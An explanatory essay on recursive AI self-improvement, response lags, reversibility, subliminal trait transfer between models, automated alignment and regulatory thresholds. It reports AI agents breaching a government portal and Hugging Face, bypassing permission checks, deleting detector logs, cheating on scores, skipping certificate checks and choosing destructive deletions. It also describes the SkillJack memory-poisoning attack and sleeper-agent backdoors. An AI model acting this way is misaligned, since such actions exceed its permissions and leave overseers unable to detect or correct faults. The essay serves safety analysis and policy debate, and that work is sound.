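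Eth and Davidson raise their estimate to between 1 and 4 because efficiency figures don't capture some improvements in what models can do. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing number of chips to experiment with, while the model holds the number fixed. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top there is an explosion. Eth and Davidson put the chance of an explosion at 30% to 60% if hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene, though they were reluctant to publish a number.

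### Whether computing power would hold AI back

Much of the uncertainty about the speed of AI development comes from experiments. A company might have a million AIs doing research, but they could still spend most of their time waiting for chips to test their ideas on.

In economics terms, thinking and computing power may be substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, clever researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by choosing better ones. If they are complements, more researchers are of little use without more chips. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other, and is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

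Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily computing can substitute for labor in AI research, using records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies responded by using more of it per employee. From the strength of that response, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes the two inputs good substitutes.

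They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models, because a result on a small model may not hold for a large one. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra thinking would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

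The two answers imply opposite futures, and the data are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training. This assumption is a particular problem for the second version, because it makes the number of large experiments constant. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

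Eth and Davidson suggest some ways around the computing bottleneck. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, so small experiments can sometimes stand in for large ones. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts and stop it once the result is clear. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power an experiment needs, although this helps less if the best models keep growing and only experiments close to their size are informative.

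*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows a similar split among people in the field. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Some researchers saw computing power as an engineering problem that more chips would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

People could be a bottleneck as well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves a limit for the case where AI can do only a share α of research tasks. Even with unlimited computing power, research capacity cannot exceed

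*H* ÷ (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

where *H* is what the human workforce could do alone and σ, which is below 1, measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. If it can't do so at all, σ is 0. Automating half the tasks then at most doubles capacity, automating 90% raises it at most tenfold, and automating 99% at most a hundredfold. At σ = 0.5 the same three limits are four, a hundred and ten thousand. A few tasks that only people can do may hold research back severely, but the limit rises steeply as the last of them disappear.

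This is the best argument for expecting gradual progress, and it depends on humans still having to do some of the tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives less weight to the general tendency of research to get harder, suggesting that this might slow progress only slightly once developers can run very large numbers of AI researchers. However, it leaves open whether such systems could move beyond the concepts they learned from people.

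### When improvements start to reinforce each other

The *r* model assumes that AI already does all the research. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) drops this assumption and asks when the self-improvement loop begins to amplify itself while people are still part of it. The answer resembles an epidemic's reproduction number. An epidemic spreads if each patient infects more than one other person.

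Suppose an AI model gets slightly better at research. This makes later research more productive, and Burtsev calls the size of the effect the recursive gain. Some of the gain gets lost on the way to the next model, because proposals fail their tests, reviewers turn them down, or nobody has the computing power to try them. Meanwhile, research gets harder as the field advances. The reproduction number is

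recursive gain × share that survives ÷ rate at which research gets harder.

With a gain of 3, a surviving share of one half and a difficulty of 2, the number is 0.75, and the effect of each improvement dies away. If the company organises its work better and 80% of the gain survives, the number rises to 1.2, and improvements begin to build on each other. The AI is no more capable than before, so a test of its abilities would not have shown the change.

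The third element is delay, the time between an improvement and the greater research ability it produces in a later system. Delay limits how fast the loop can amplify itself, but does not affect whether it does. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of six months, the extra capability from an improvement takes at least 1.9 years to double, however many chips the company buys. With a reproduction number of 2 and the same delay, it takes at least six months.

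In Burtsev's model, the pace of progress is not a reliable warning of trouble. A company can speed up by hiring people and buying chips while its reproduction number stays below 1. It can also cross 1 with no visible change at first, because amplification starts from almost nothing. The first sign of trouble could therefore appear long after the crossing.

Monitoring companies one at a time could also miss self-amplifying improvement. Suppose two companies each have an internal reproduction number of 0.8, and ideas from the other company add 0.3. Neither company amplifies its own improvements alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

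An explosion need not follow if the number rises above 1. The number can fall below 1 again as research gets harder, which stops the amplification, though a new breakthrough might restart it. In Burtsev's simulations, the time from roughly human-level AI to far more capable systems ranges from under six months to more than 50 years, depending only on the recursive gain. These times are not forecasts, because he chose the inputs to illustrate the possibilities and nobody has measured the gain in practice.

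### Whether the loop is strong enough today

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt so far to find out whether the feedback loops in AI development are strong enough to produce self-sustaining acceleration. The paper defines this as AI progress that speeds up without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. It concludes that the loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be getting stronger.

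Their test multiplies three numbers and asks whether the result exceeds 1. One is the return to research, which they put at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Another is how much better algorithms raise a model's capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and get a value of about 6.5. The remaining number is how much a more capable model helps research. This is the one nobody knows, so they work out how large it would have to be:

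1 × 6.5 × *x* > 1, so *x* > 0.15.

Each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude now makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%.

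Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and small changes to it can greatly change the result. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2% to 4% per point. But one of the studies they list puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only triples, that would lower the required figure from 15% to about 7%, and the loop would already meet it. The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those points would have added 19%, above the required 15%.

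Their conclusion is therefore a reasonable best guess, but not one to rely on heavily in a decision about safety. They say the model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The calculation also leaves out the revenue from better AI, which pays for more chips, and more chips improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower, but AI companies keep adding hardware in the meantime.

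They also say acceleration might be narrow. AI might improve rapidly at work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, without gaining much judgement or ability to learn in unfamiliar settings. Or acceleration might be a brief growth spurt. For example, if a piece of software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can double its speed only once and then has to find something else to improve.

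The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In a 2026 guest essay for the blog Noahpinion, he claims that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. The 9% and 15% figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a shortfall of less than a factor of two. Much of the difference could come from differing estimates of how much AI helps today. With METR's lower productivity figures, Cunningham and colleagues' method would give a shortfall of a factor of roughly 3.5 to 7, much closer to Naam's.

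Naam's strongest evidence comes from inside OpenAI. The company's models succeeded without human help on 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate was 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July's results were no better than the average for the first seven months of the year. On METR's coding tests, by contrast, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people three hours. Real research is evidently much messier than the tests.

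This is good evidence that full recursive self-improvement is not close at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence about recursive AI development, because a model that needs frequent help can still save its supervisor a lot of time. The flat trend might also be misleading if researchers give better models harder tasks of the same length. Naam admits that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

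Forecasters also disagree. In August 2025, METR published a pilot study of forecasts about the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. The median expert gave a 20% chance that this growth would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting competitions, gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI capable of building its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with the other two, because an AI could build its successor without making progress three times as fast. The pilot study also predates the evidence from 2026. Still, even an 8% chance is significant if the event would leave people unable to correct a serious fault.

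### How long correction takes

The response lag is the time it takes to detect a problem, decide what to do and act. Any one of these steps can take far longer than the other two, and speeding up the shorter steps then reduces the total lag only slightly.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September. Detection therefore took between six and eleven weeks, and reporting took at least another ten days. If the government depended on OpenAI to tell it about the access, it could not begin deciding how to respond until twelve weeks after the access occurred.

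The other case went faster. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began. After tracing a breach, a company still has to find out why its agents behaved as they did and change the systems that allowed it.

Two incidents can't establish a normal response time. People tend to hear only about incidents that someone eventually found, so the average might be longer than these two suggest. But companies learn from such failures, so the next detection might take only hours. Neither incident involved a fault passing from a model to its successor. Such a fault could be harder to notice than an intrusion because it might leave no victim to complain.

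A company can decide quickly, since an executive can stop a training run the same day, but a new law takes much longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. New York was quicker with its RAISE Act, which covers frontier models. The state legislature passed it in June 2025, and it takes effect about a year and a half later, on 1 January 2027.

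Once a law gives a regulator the power to stop a training run, the regulator can act without waiting for parliament. It is then fair to compare the speed of AI development with the time the regulator needs to investigate and issue an order. But a government has this advantage only if it passes the law before it needs it.

Fixing a fault also takes time. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training that adjusts a finished model's behaviour, is much quicker than training a model from scratch. If fine-tuning can't remove the fault, the developer may have to repeat months of work. Progress that speeds up training makes correction more urgent, but it would also shorten this retraining.

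### Putting the two speeds together

If a problem appears on the day AI takes over all the research, the model with a first doubling of four months implies that software would improve by about 60% during a twelve-week response, whether *r* is 0.7, 1.2 or 2. During the 18 months that New York's law took, software would improve about ninefold with *r* at 0.7 and more than fiftyfold with *r* at 1.2. With *r* at 2, the model would have broken down four months before the law took effect.

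So *r* matters little if the response is quick at the start, but a great deal if it is slow. The timing of the problem also matters. A year after full automation, the next doubling would take about eight months at *r* = 0.7, under three months at 1.2, and about two weeks at 2. A twelve-week lag that was tolerable in the first month could then span several doublings.

These figures measure how much AI improves, which shows whether the people responding to a problem would still be dealing with roughly the system they had studied. They don't measure how much harm AI does, since software could improve fiftyfold without producing a fault that people can't correct.

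People who trust ordinary correction have a good case on present evidence. The best estimate puts the loop below the self-sustaining level, and experiments and human tasks may keep it there. A company that can trace a breach in nine days also has some ability to respond. They can add that a developer could shorten the response lag by assigning some of its AI workers to find faults.

However, the share of the automated workforce moved away from capability research would have to keep growing. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) shows that if *r* is above 1, diverting a constant share only delays the explosion. With *r* at about 1.4, turning the explosion into steady exponential growth would mean diverting 47% of the workforce when AI is ten times as capable as today, and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable. A company in a race would find that hard to sustain. The result also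 concerns only the pace of progress, not whether the diverted workers would find the faults.

Supporters of a ban can use the same evidence. Nobody can measure *r* under full automation until full automation has happened, and by then a high value would leave little time to respond. They would argue that if self-amplification can also begin unnoticed, proof that development has outrun correction will come only after it has happened. This is a strong argument against waiting until acceleration is obvious to pass new laws. It is weaker against an existing rule that someone can enforce within days, provided that detection is equally quick.

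Even when laws are passed in advance, detecting a problem still takes time. In the Australian case, detection took at least half of the twelve weeks, at a time when people still directed the research. The harm from such a delay depends on what can still be undone when it ends. Cancelling an intruder's password takes minutes, but removing a fault from an AI system may take much longer if that system has already helped to train a successor.

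## Working out which changes can be undone

A timely correction can still fail because the fault survives it or because nobody is left who can apply it. How likely this is depends on what has changed. A company can replace a faulty file in minutes, but a country may need a decade to rebuild an industry it has let close. The table covers six changes that recursive AI development could bring. The repair times are rough judgements because nobody has yet attempted most of these repairs.

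| Change | What would restore the earlier state | Who could do it | How long | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty model still inside the company | Loading a stored copy of an earlier model | The developer | Hours or days | Whatever the faulty model did, wrote or leaked |
| A fault passed to successors | Retraining every affected model from a clean ancestor | The developer, if it knows which models helped to train which | Months | Traces in data, code and tools that nobody checked |
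| Published or stolen weights | Deleting every copy | Police or a hosting company at first, then nobody | Hours at first, then never | Copies in unknown hands |
| Published research methods | Making everyone forget them | Nobody | Never | The knowledge, though using it still takes chips |
| Lost human research skill | Training a new generation of researchers | Universities and companies, while some experts remain | Years | Gaps where nobody wrote the knowledge down |
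| Economic or military dependence | Rebuilding services and armed forces to work without the AI | Governments and companies, often only if their rivals do the same | Years or decades | Losses during the change, and an advantage for anyone who refuses |

### Restoring an earlier model

A developer that has stored an earlier model can restore it exactly, which gives people who trust ordinary correction a very good argument. A copy of the file that holds the model's weights, run with the same software, is the same model. Few technologies allow this. Storing a model costs almost nothing compared with training it, so a developer can keep every generation, along with many snapshots from each training run, and nothing that goes wrong later will change the stored copies.

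A fault in a model can itself always be undone, as long as somebody has kept a good copy from before it appeared. Any argument that recursive AI development can produce irreversible failures therefore has to rely on something outside the model file.

Restoring the file doesn't undo what the faulty model has already done. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that controls a power grid. Engineers can restore the old software at once, but that won't stop a blackout that is already spreading.

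The model may also have left something behind for other systems to use. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that bypasses a permission check to finish a repair. If it saves the trick as a reusable skill, later agents can use it without seeing the original task. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, report an attack called SkillJack that exploits this. The attacker plants a false record in an agent's memory, the agent turns it into a skill, and the skill can remain after someone deletes the record.

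The developer also has to know which copy is free of the fault. Suppose a company produces a new generation every three months and discovers a fault nine months after it first appeared. It has to go back three generations and give up everything useful it has gained since, while its competitors keep their own gains. The longer the response lag, the more progress it loses. If it can't date the fault, it has to guess how far back to go.

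A model can be copied exactly, which makes it easy to restore but also makes theft permanent, because a stolen copy works as well as the original and never wears out. Published methods are even harder to recall, because a good idea can fit in a short paper or in someone's head. But a method is useless to anyone without the chips to run it, and may be obsolete in two years, so a permanent change isn't necessarily dangerous.

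An organization can lose a skill without deciding to give it up. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, and later found that it had kept few records of the process and that most of the people who understood it had left. Engineers made it again after years of delay. A company whose researchers have spent five years approving the work of AI agents could similarly be left with a stored model from five years ago and few people who remember how to improve it by hand.

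Dependence is sometimes easier to reverse than it looks. European countries replaced most of the gas they bought from Russia within about two years of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, at great expense. They could do this because other countries had gas to sell. Dependence on an AI system could be harder to reverse if the alternative is people who can do the same work, because there may no longer be enough of them.

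### How a successor can inherit a fault

Most of the technical dispute is about faults that pass from a model to its successors. A model that helps build its successor can write some of the training data, help decide what training rewards, and write the tests the successor has to pass. It could pass on a fault in any of these ways.

Rewards are the easiest to follow. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more common. If a faulty model writes the scoring rule or acts as the judge, its blind spots affect what the successor learns. Gong and colleagues give the example of a developer considering two changes to a system, one of which leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and the other 30%. Picking between them at random gives an average of 20%, but a judge that looks only at finished tasks might always prefer the more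 harmful change, which would raise the rate to 30%. This can happen without anyone intending it, and even when the judge applies its own standard correctly.

A model that overlooks a certain kind of security hole is also unlikely to write a test for it, so its successor may have the same hole and pass every test. Sometimes a system interferes with the test itself. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Researchers wanted to stop it from falsely claiming to have used tools, and they had a hidden detector for such claims. One version of the agent removed the log entries that the detector needed and left the fault in place.

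Searching training data and deleting anything objectionable may not stop one model from passing its traits to another, as Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a model that it loved owls, asked it to continue lists of numbers, and filtered out any answer that contained anything other than numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers and asked it to name its favourite animal. With GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, the share of answers naming the owl rose from about 12% to more than 60%. Misalignment could pass between models in the same way, and traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning.

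Cloud and colleagues favour an explanation that depends on the teacher and student having started with the same weights. Training the student to copy the teacher's numbers moves its weights towards the teacher's, and the student uses those same weights to answer questions about animals. They proved that when the starting weights match, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher on the task the teacher was trained for. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from unrelated models.

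This limit matters for recursive AI development because, if faults passed only between related models, a developer could block them by training each successor from new starting weights. Recent evidence makes that look less reliable. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the starting weights, training data, size and design of small models, and found that preferences for animals could pass between models despite each of these differences.

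The effect was usually much weaker between unrelated models. When both models came from the same Pythia model, 97% of the students trained on the teacher's numbers developed a stronger preference than any student in a comparison group. Between Pythia and OLMo, another model family, the figure was 14%. That is well above chance, but the typical increase among those students was only about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 35 between identical models.

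Another training method closed much of this gap. The student writes the text itself, and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each next word. With this method, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Tang and colleagues note that developers increasingly use this kind of training. Filtering the text is of little use because the student wrote it. Misalignment can also pass this way, according to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026).

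Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested the transfer of a more worrying trait than a liking for bears in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts when it could have archived or suspended them. They then had it carry out safe tasks, such as listing directories, and discarded every record that named a destructive tool or contained words such as "remove" or "wipe". On new tasks where deleting was possible but unnecessary, students trained on the remaining records chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. When the agents could act over several turns, about a third of the students' attempts ended with something permanently destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original.

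Those averages cover a wide range, from under 9% to almost 60% across three repetitions of the main experiment. Some of the increase in the simpler test also came from the training format, since a control group with a harmless teacher showed part of it too. When agents could investigate before acting, the control group's increase disappeared, but the increase due to the teacher's habit remained.

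Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, think the whole effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with a moderate number of additional weights, faded with more or fewer, and disappeared when they adjusted all the model's weights. It also depended on the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. A student trained with its usual instructions named the wolf in up to 50% of its answers, but in about 13% when those instructions were missing.

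Tang and colleagues did get preferences to pass when they adjusted all the weights, though in a much smaller model. The disagreement is unresolved. If Nief and colleagues are right, developers may be able to prevent most of this inheritance by choosing their training method carefully, which would be an easy safeguard. But their observation about instructions could also be worrying, because a fault that appears only in some settings is easy to miss.

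### What happens over several generations

Almost all of this research covers a single step from teacher to student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied ten steps in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained a model with seven billion parameters to favour owls and had it produce number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those sequences, and used that copy to produce the numbers for training the next. Only the first model was trained on text about owls.

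The first model mentioned owls in every answer. Its immediate students mentioned them in 56% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The trait faded slowly, and ten generations were too few to show whether it would reach zero.

When Vo and colleagues removed the usual instructions, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, so anyone testing them that way would have concluded that the trait was gone. But their internal activity was still shifted towards the first model on every question. Vo and colleagues then added the internal difference between a tenth-generation model and the original to the original model while it was answering. The original model began naming owls in 19% of its answers, even without the usual instructions, which showed that the tenth-generation models had kept the trait even though their answers didn't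 reveal it.

These results concern one harmless trait in one small model. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three chains because the teachers' output was likely to survive the filter, so a typical chain might lose the trait sooner. In a further chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, few of its answers passed the filter, and the trait disappeared. Their measurement also needed the original teachers for comparison, and a developer looking for a fault it doesn't know about would have no such teachers.

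A trait might also grow from one generation to the next, which would be much more dangerous. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues tested for this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) by repeatedly training models on their predecessors' output. In most cases the trait weakened or stayed the same, and where it grew, the model usually became less coherent. They could reliably make a trait grow only when they kept training the same model to prefer its own answers. The growth disappeared when they started each round with a fresh model.

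This suggests a practical rule of starting each generation from clean weights. Although less convenient, it gives a developer a good deal of protection against growing faults. But Vo and colleagues did start afresh every time, and the trait they studied still survived for ten generations. Starting afresh appears to be better at stopping faults from growing than at removing those already in the data.

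Faults can persist in the instructions around a model as well as in its weights. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment with Hyperagents, a system in which one agent improves both another agent and its own method of improving it. Some of the practice tasks used websites whose security certificates failed the normal check, so the system added a standing instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further improvement on practice tasks without this problem. An engineer who read the instruction could have deleted it because it was in plain language, but nobody can yet do that with a preference spread across billions of weights.

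Evidence about longer sequences is limited. The experiments that Pu and colleagues compare range from two rounds of training to 100 search steps, and these units can't be put on a common scale to show how long a fault lasts. Pu and colleagues also cite an earlier survey that found little evidence about whether repairs hold in successor systems. Gong and colleagues ask how to distinguish a fault that is gone from one that current tests miss. They propose an experiment in which researchers plant a fault, let the system build on it, remove the source, repair what remains, and then let the system continue improving to see whether the fault returns.

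### Whether AI can do the repairs

Doubts about whether a model's faults can be repaired predate current systems. In 2024, *Sleeper Agents* reported on language models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when they saw a particular cue. The usual safety training of the time did not remove the behaviour. The result showed that a planted fault could survive such training, but not how often a similar fault would arise by accident. Models and training methods have changed a great deal since then.

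*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on the other side. The researchers had teams of AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, and saw the resulting model's scores on several tests. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

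The agents reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to a test the agents never knew about, and the best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for the same tests, and together they covered seven of the faults. The best AI method did better on all seven, after an average of about six hours' work. This comparison favours the AI agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

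Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to recursive AI development. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found a set of 2,400 training examples that brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The version Anthropic released, after full safety training, scored 72%.

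A weaker model did most of the measured repair on a stronger one within three days, which is evidence that correction can scale. AI research labour cost only roughly $4 an hour in this study, and a developer that speeds up its capability research can use the same tools to speed up repairs. We should therefore expect fixing a fault to take much less than months, at least when the fault is easy to measure.

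The agents improved their methods by watching a score, so someone first had to know that the fault existed and build good tests for it. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one test, the result did not carry over to other tests. The owl experiment shows why a fault can be hard to find. Without the usual instructions, Vo and colleagues' tenth-generation models scored a perfect zero for owls, so an AI agent trying to improve that score would have had nothing to do.

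Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the repairs would last through extensive further training. They also expect some harder faults to appear only during tasks that take an agent several days, which would make each attempt at repair much slower. They propose training a model to predict the next generation's faults from those of earlier ones, and automatically turning a few examples of a new fault into a test. Both would help with detection, but neither has been shown to work yet.

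The agents doing the repairs need checking as well. Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to hide the cheating.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how things could go wrong even with honest agents. Some alignment questions have no clear score, and people find it hard to judge the answers. Research on these questions could contain systematic errors that both the people and the agents miss. The developer would then release a misaligned successor while sincerely believing it was safe. This is worse than a visible failure because nobody would be looking for a remedy.

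The study shows that known, measurable faults are becoming easy to fix, but not that correction will keep up in general. As fixing these faults gets easier, the time needed to notice them becomes a larger part of the response lag. A threshold meant to protect against inherited faults should therefore depend less on whether developers can retrain a model and more on how long a fault could go unnoticed.

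Those who think ordinary correction is enough can point to retraining from scratch. A developer that keeps an archive of human-written data and code from before the fault began can build a clean model if it still has people or trusted tools to do the work. Within one company, an inherited fault is therefore very expensive to remove, but it can be removed. Removal becomes impossible if the affected models have spread beyond the company or if nobody discovers a reason to retrain.

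### When no single step is decisive

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future even without a fault that someone could in principle identify, unlike in the cases so far. Governments serve human interests partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If AI increasingly fills these roles, institutions can prosper while giving less weight to what people want.

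People could lose influence through a series of sensible steps and end up unable to reverse the process, even if no AI is plotting anything. A company automates its accounts to save money, and a competitor has to follow. A ministry lets AI draft its rules because the drafts are good. As more of the state's revenue comes from a few AI companies, the companies' wishes start to matter more than those of voters, and voters find it harder to pass laws that would restore the balance. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence in the economy, politics and culture to reinforce one another in this way.

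Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing power. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, such as those from manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption, which weaken a society until an event it could once have survived makes it collapse. The final event would be easy to identify, but preventing it alone would have left the society just as fragile.

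There are good reasons to doubt that such a process has to become irreversible. A slow change gives people time to notice it while they still have votes, courts and the power to tax. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience is strongest under these conditions. Oil states offer a rough comparison, since a government that lives on oil revenue also needs its citizens less. Many such states are autocracies, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that safeguards can hold if people build them before the money arrives.

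A single threshold would probably not catch this kind of change. When many farmers pump water from the same underground reservoir, no one well empties it, but an official can measure the water level and limit pumping when it falls too low. Human influence has no comparable single measure. People might keep their incomes but lose their political power, or keep the vote but lose the expertise to use it well. A limit on how capable a single model may be would miss these losses, since widespread use of a model below the limit could also cause them.

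Supporters of a ban could take this as proof that thresholds are the wrong tool. A ban on building more capable models would slow the process if further automation depended on them. It would do less about dependence on models that companies and governments already use, so it would also need limits on how those models are used.

Several narrower thresholds might work better, each tied to one thing people need to be able to take back from AI. A hospital could practise running for a week without its AI systems, and an army could do the same in an exercise. An AI company could check each year whether its researchers can still reproduce an important result without help from AI agents. If fewer succeed each year, the company is losing the people it would need to rebuild from an old model, even if all its models so far have passed their tests.

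## Choosing what the threshold measures

Nobody can see the point of no return in advance, so a threshold has to measure something else that changes as the danger grows. Similarly, doctors can't see a stroke coming, but they can measure blood pressure and treat it when it gets too high.

A leading indicator changes before the event it signals, as a barometer falls before a cellar floods. A lagging indicator, such as a wet carpet, changes afterwards. A trigger needs leading indicators if people are to act in time, but these cause more false alarms, because most falls in the barometer aren't followed by a flood.

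The main things a threshold could measure form a rough causal chain. More computing power makes a model more capable, its developer gives it more of the research to do, the research speeds up, and people understand less of what happens and make fewer of the decisions. Measures of the early steps give more notice, while measures of the later steps are closer to the harm. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics that cover much of this chain, and warn that none tracks automation perfectly.

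### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of data takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

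Compute gives more notice than any other measure, because a developer has to plan a large training run before starting it. Such a run is also fairly hard to hide, since it needs many chips and a lot of electricity.

The same amount of compute trains a more capable model every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take about a ninth as many in two years, well below an unchanged compute limit. Developers can also stay below the limit by training a small model on the output of a large one, or by letting a model compute for longer when it answers questions.

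Anthropic once accounted for better algorithms by tracking "effective compute", which counts a gain in efficiency as if it were extra chips. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the 2024 version called for new thorough testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute. The February 2026 rewrite dropped this rule, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

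A training-compute threshold might never be crossed in the software intelligence explosion that Eth and Davidson describe, because a developer could make enormous progress without using more compute for a training run than before.

People who want development to continue up to a carefully chosen threshold need a more accurate measure than supporters of a ban do. Supporters of a ban want to stop companies from building more capable models altogether, so they can accept a limit that also catches harmless models, and can lower it every year as algorithms improve.

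In late 2026, OpenAI proposed using perplexity, together with other tests, to set limits on what models can do. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives every correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens.

Unlike compute, perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that it is hard to compare across laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from the company's internal code. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal also leaves the exact threshold open.

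### What a model can do on research tasks

A more direct approach is to give a model research tasks and score the results. Existing tests ask models to write software, repeat published experiments or choose which ideas are worth trying. Chan and colleagues also suggest comparing people alone, AI alone and mixed teams on the same tasks. If AI does better alone than with a person's help, people may have little left to contribute to that task. These comparisons are expensive because they require recruiting and paying skilled researchers.

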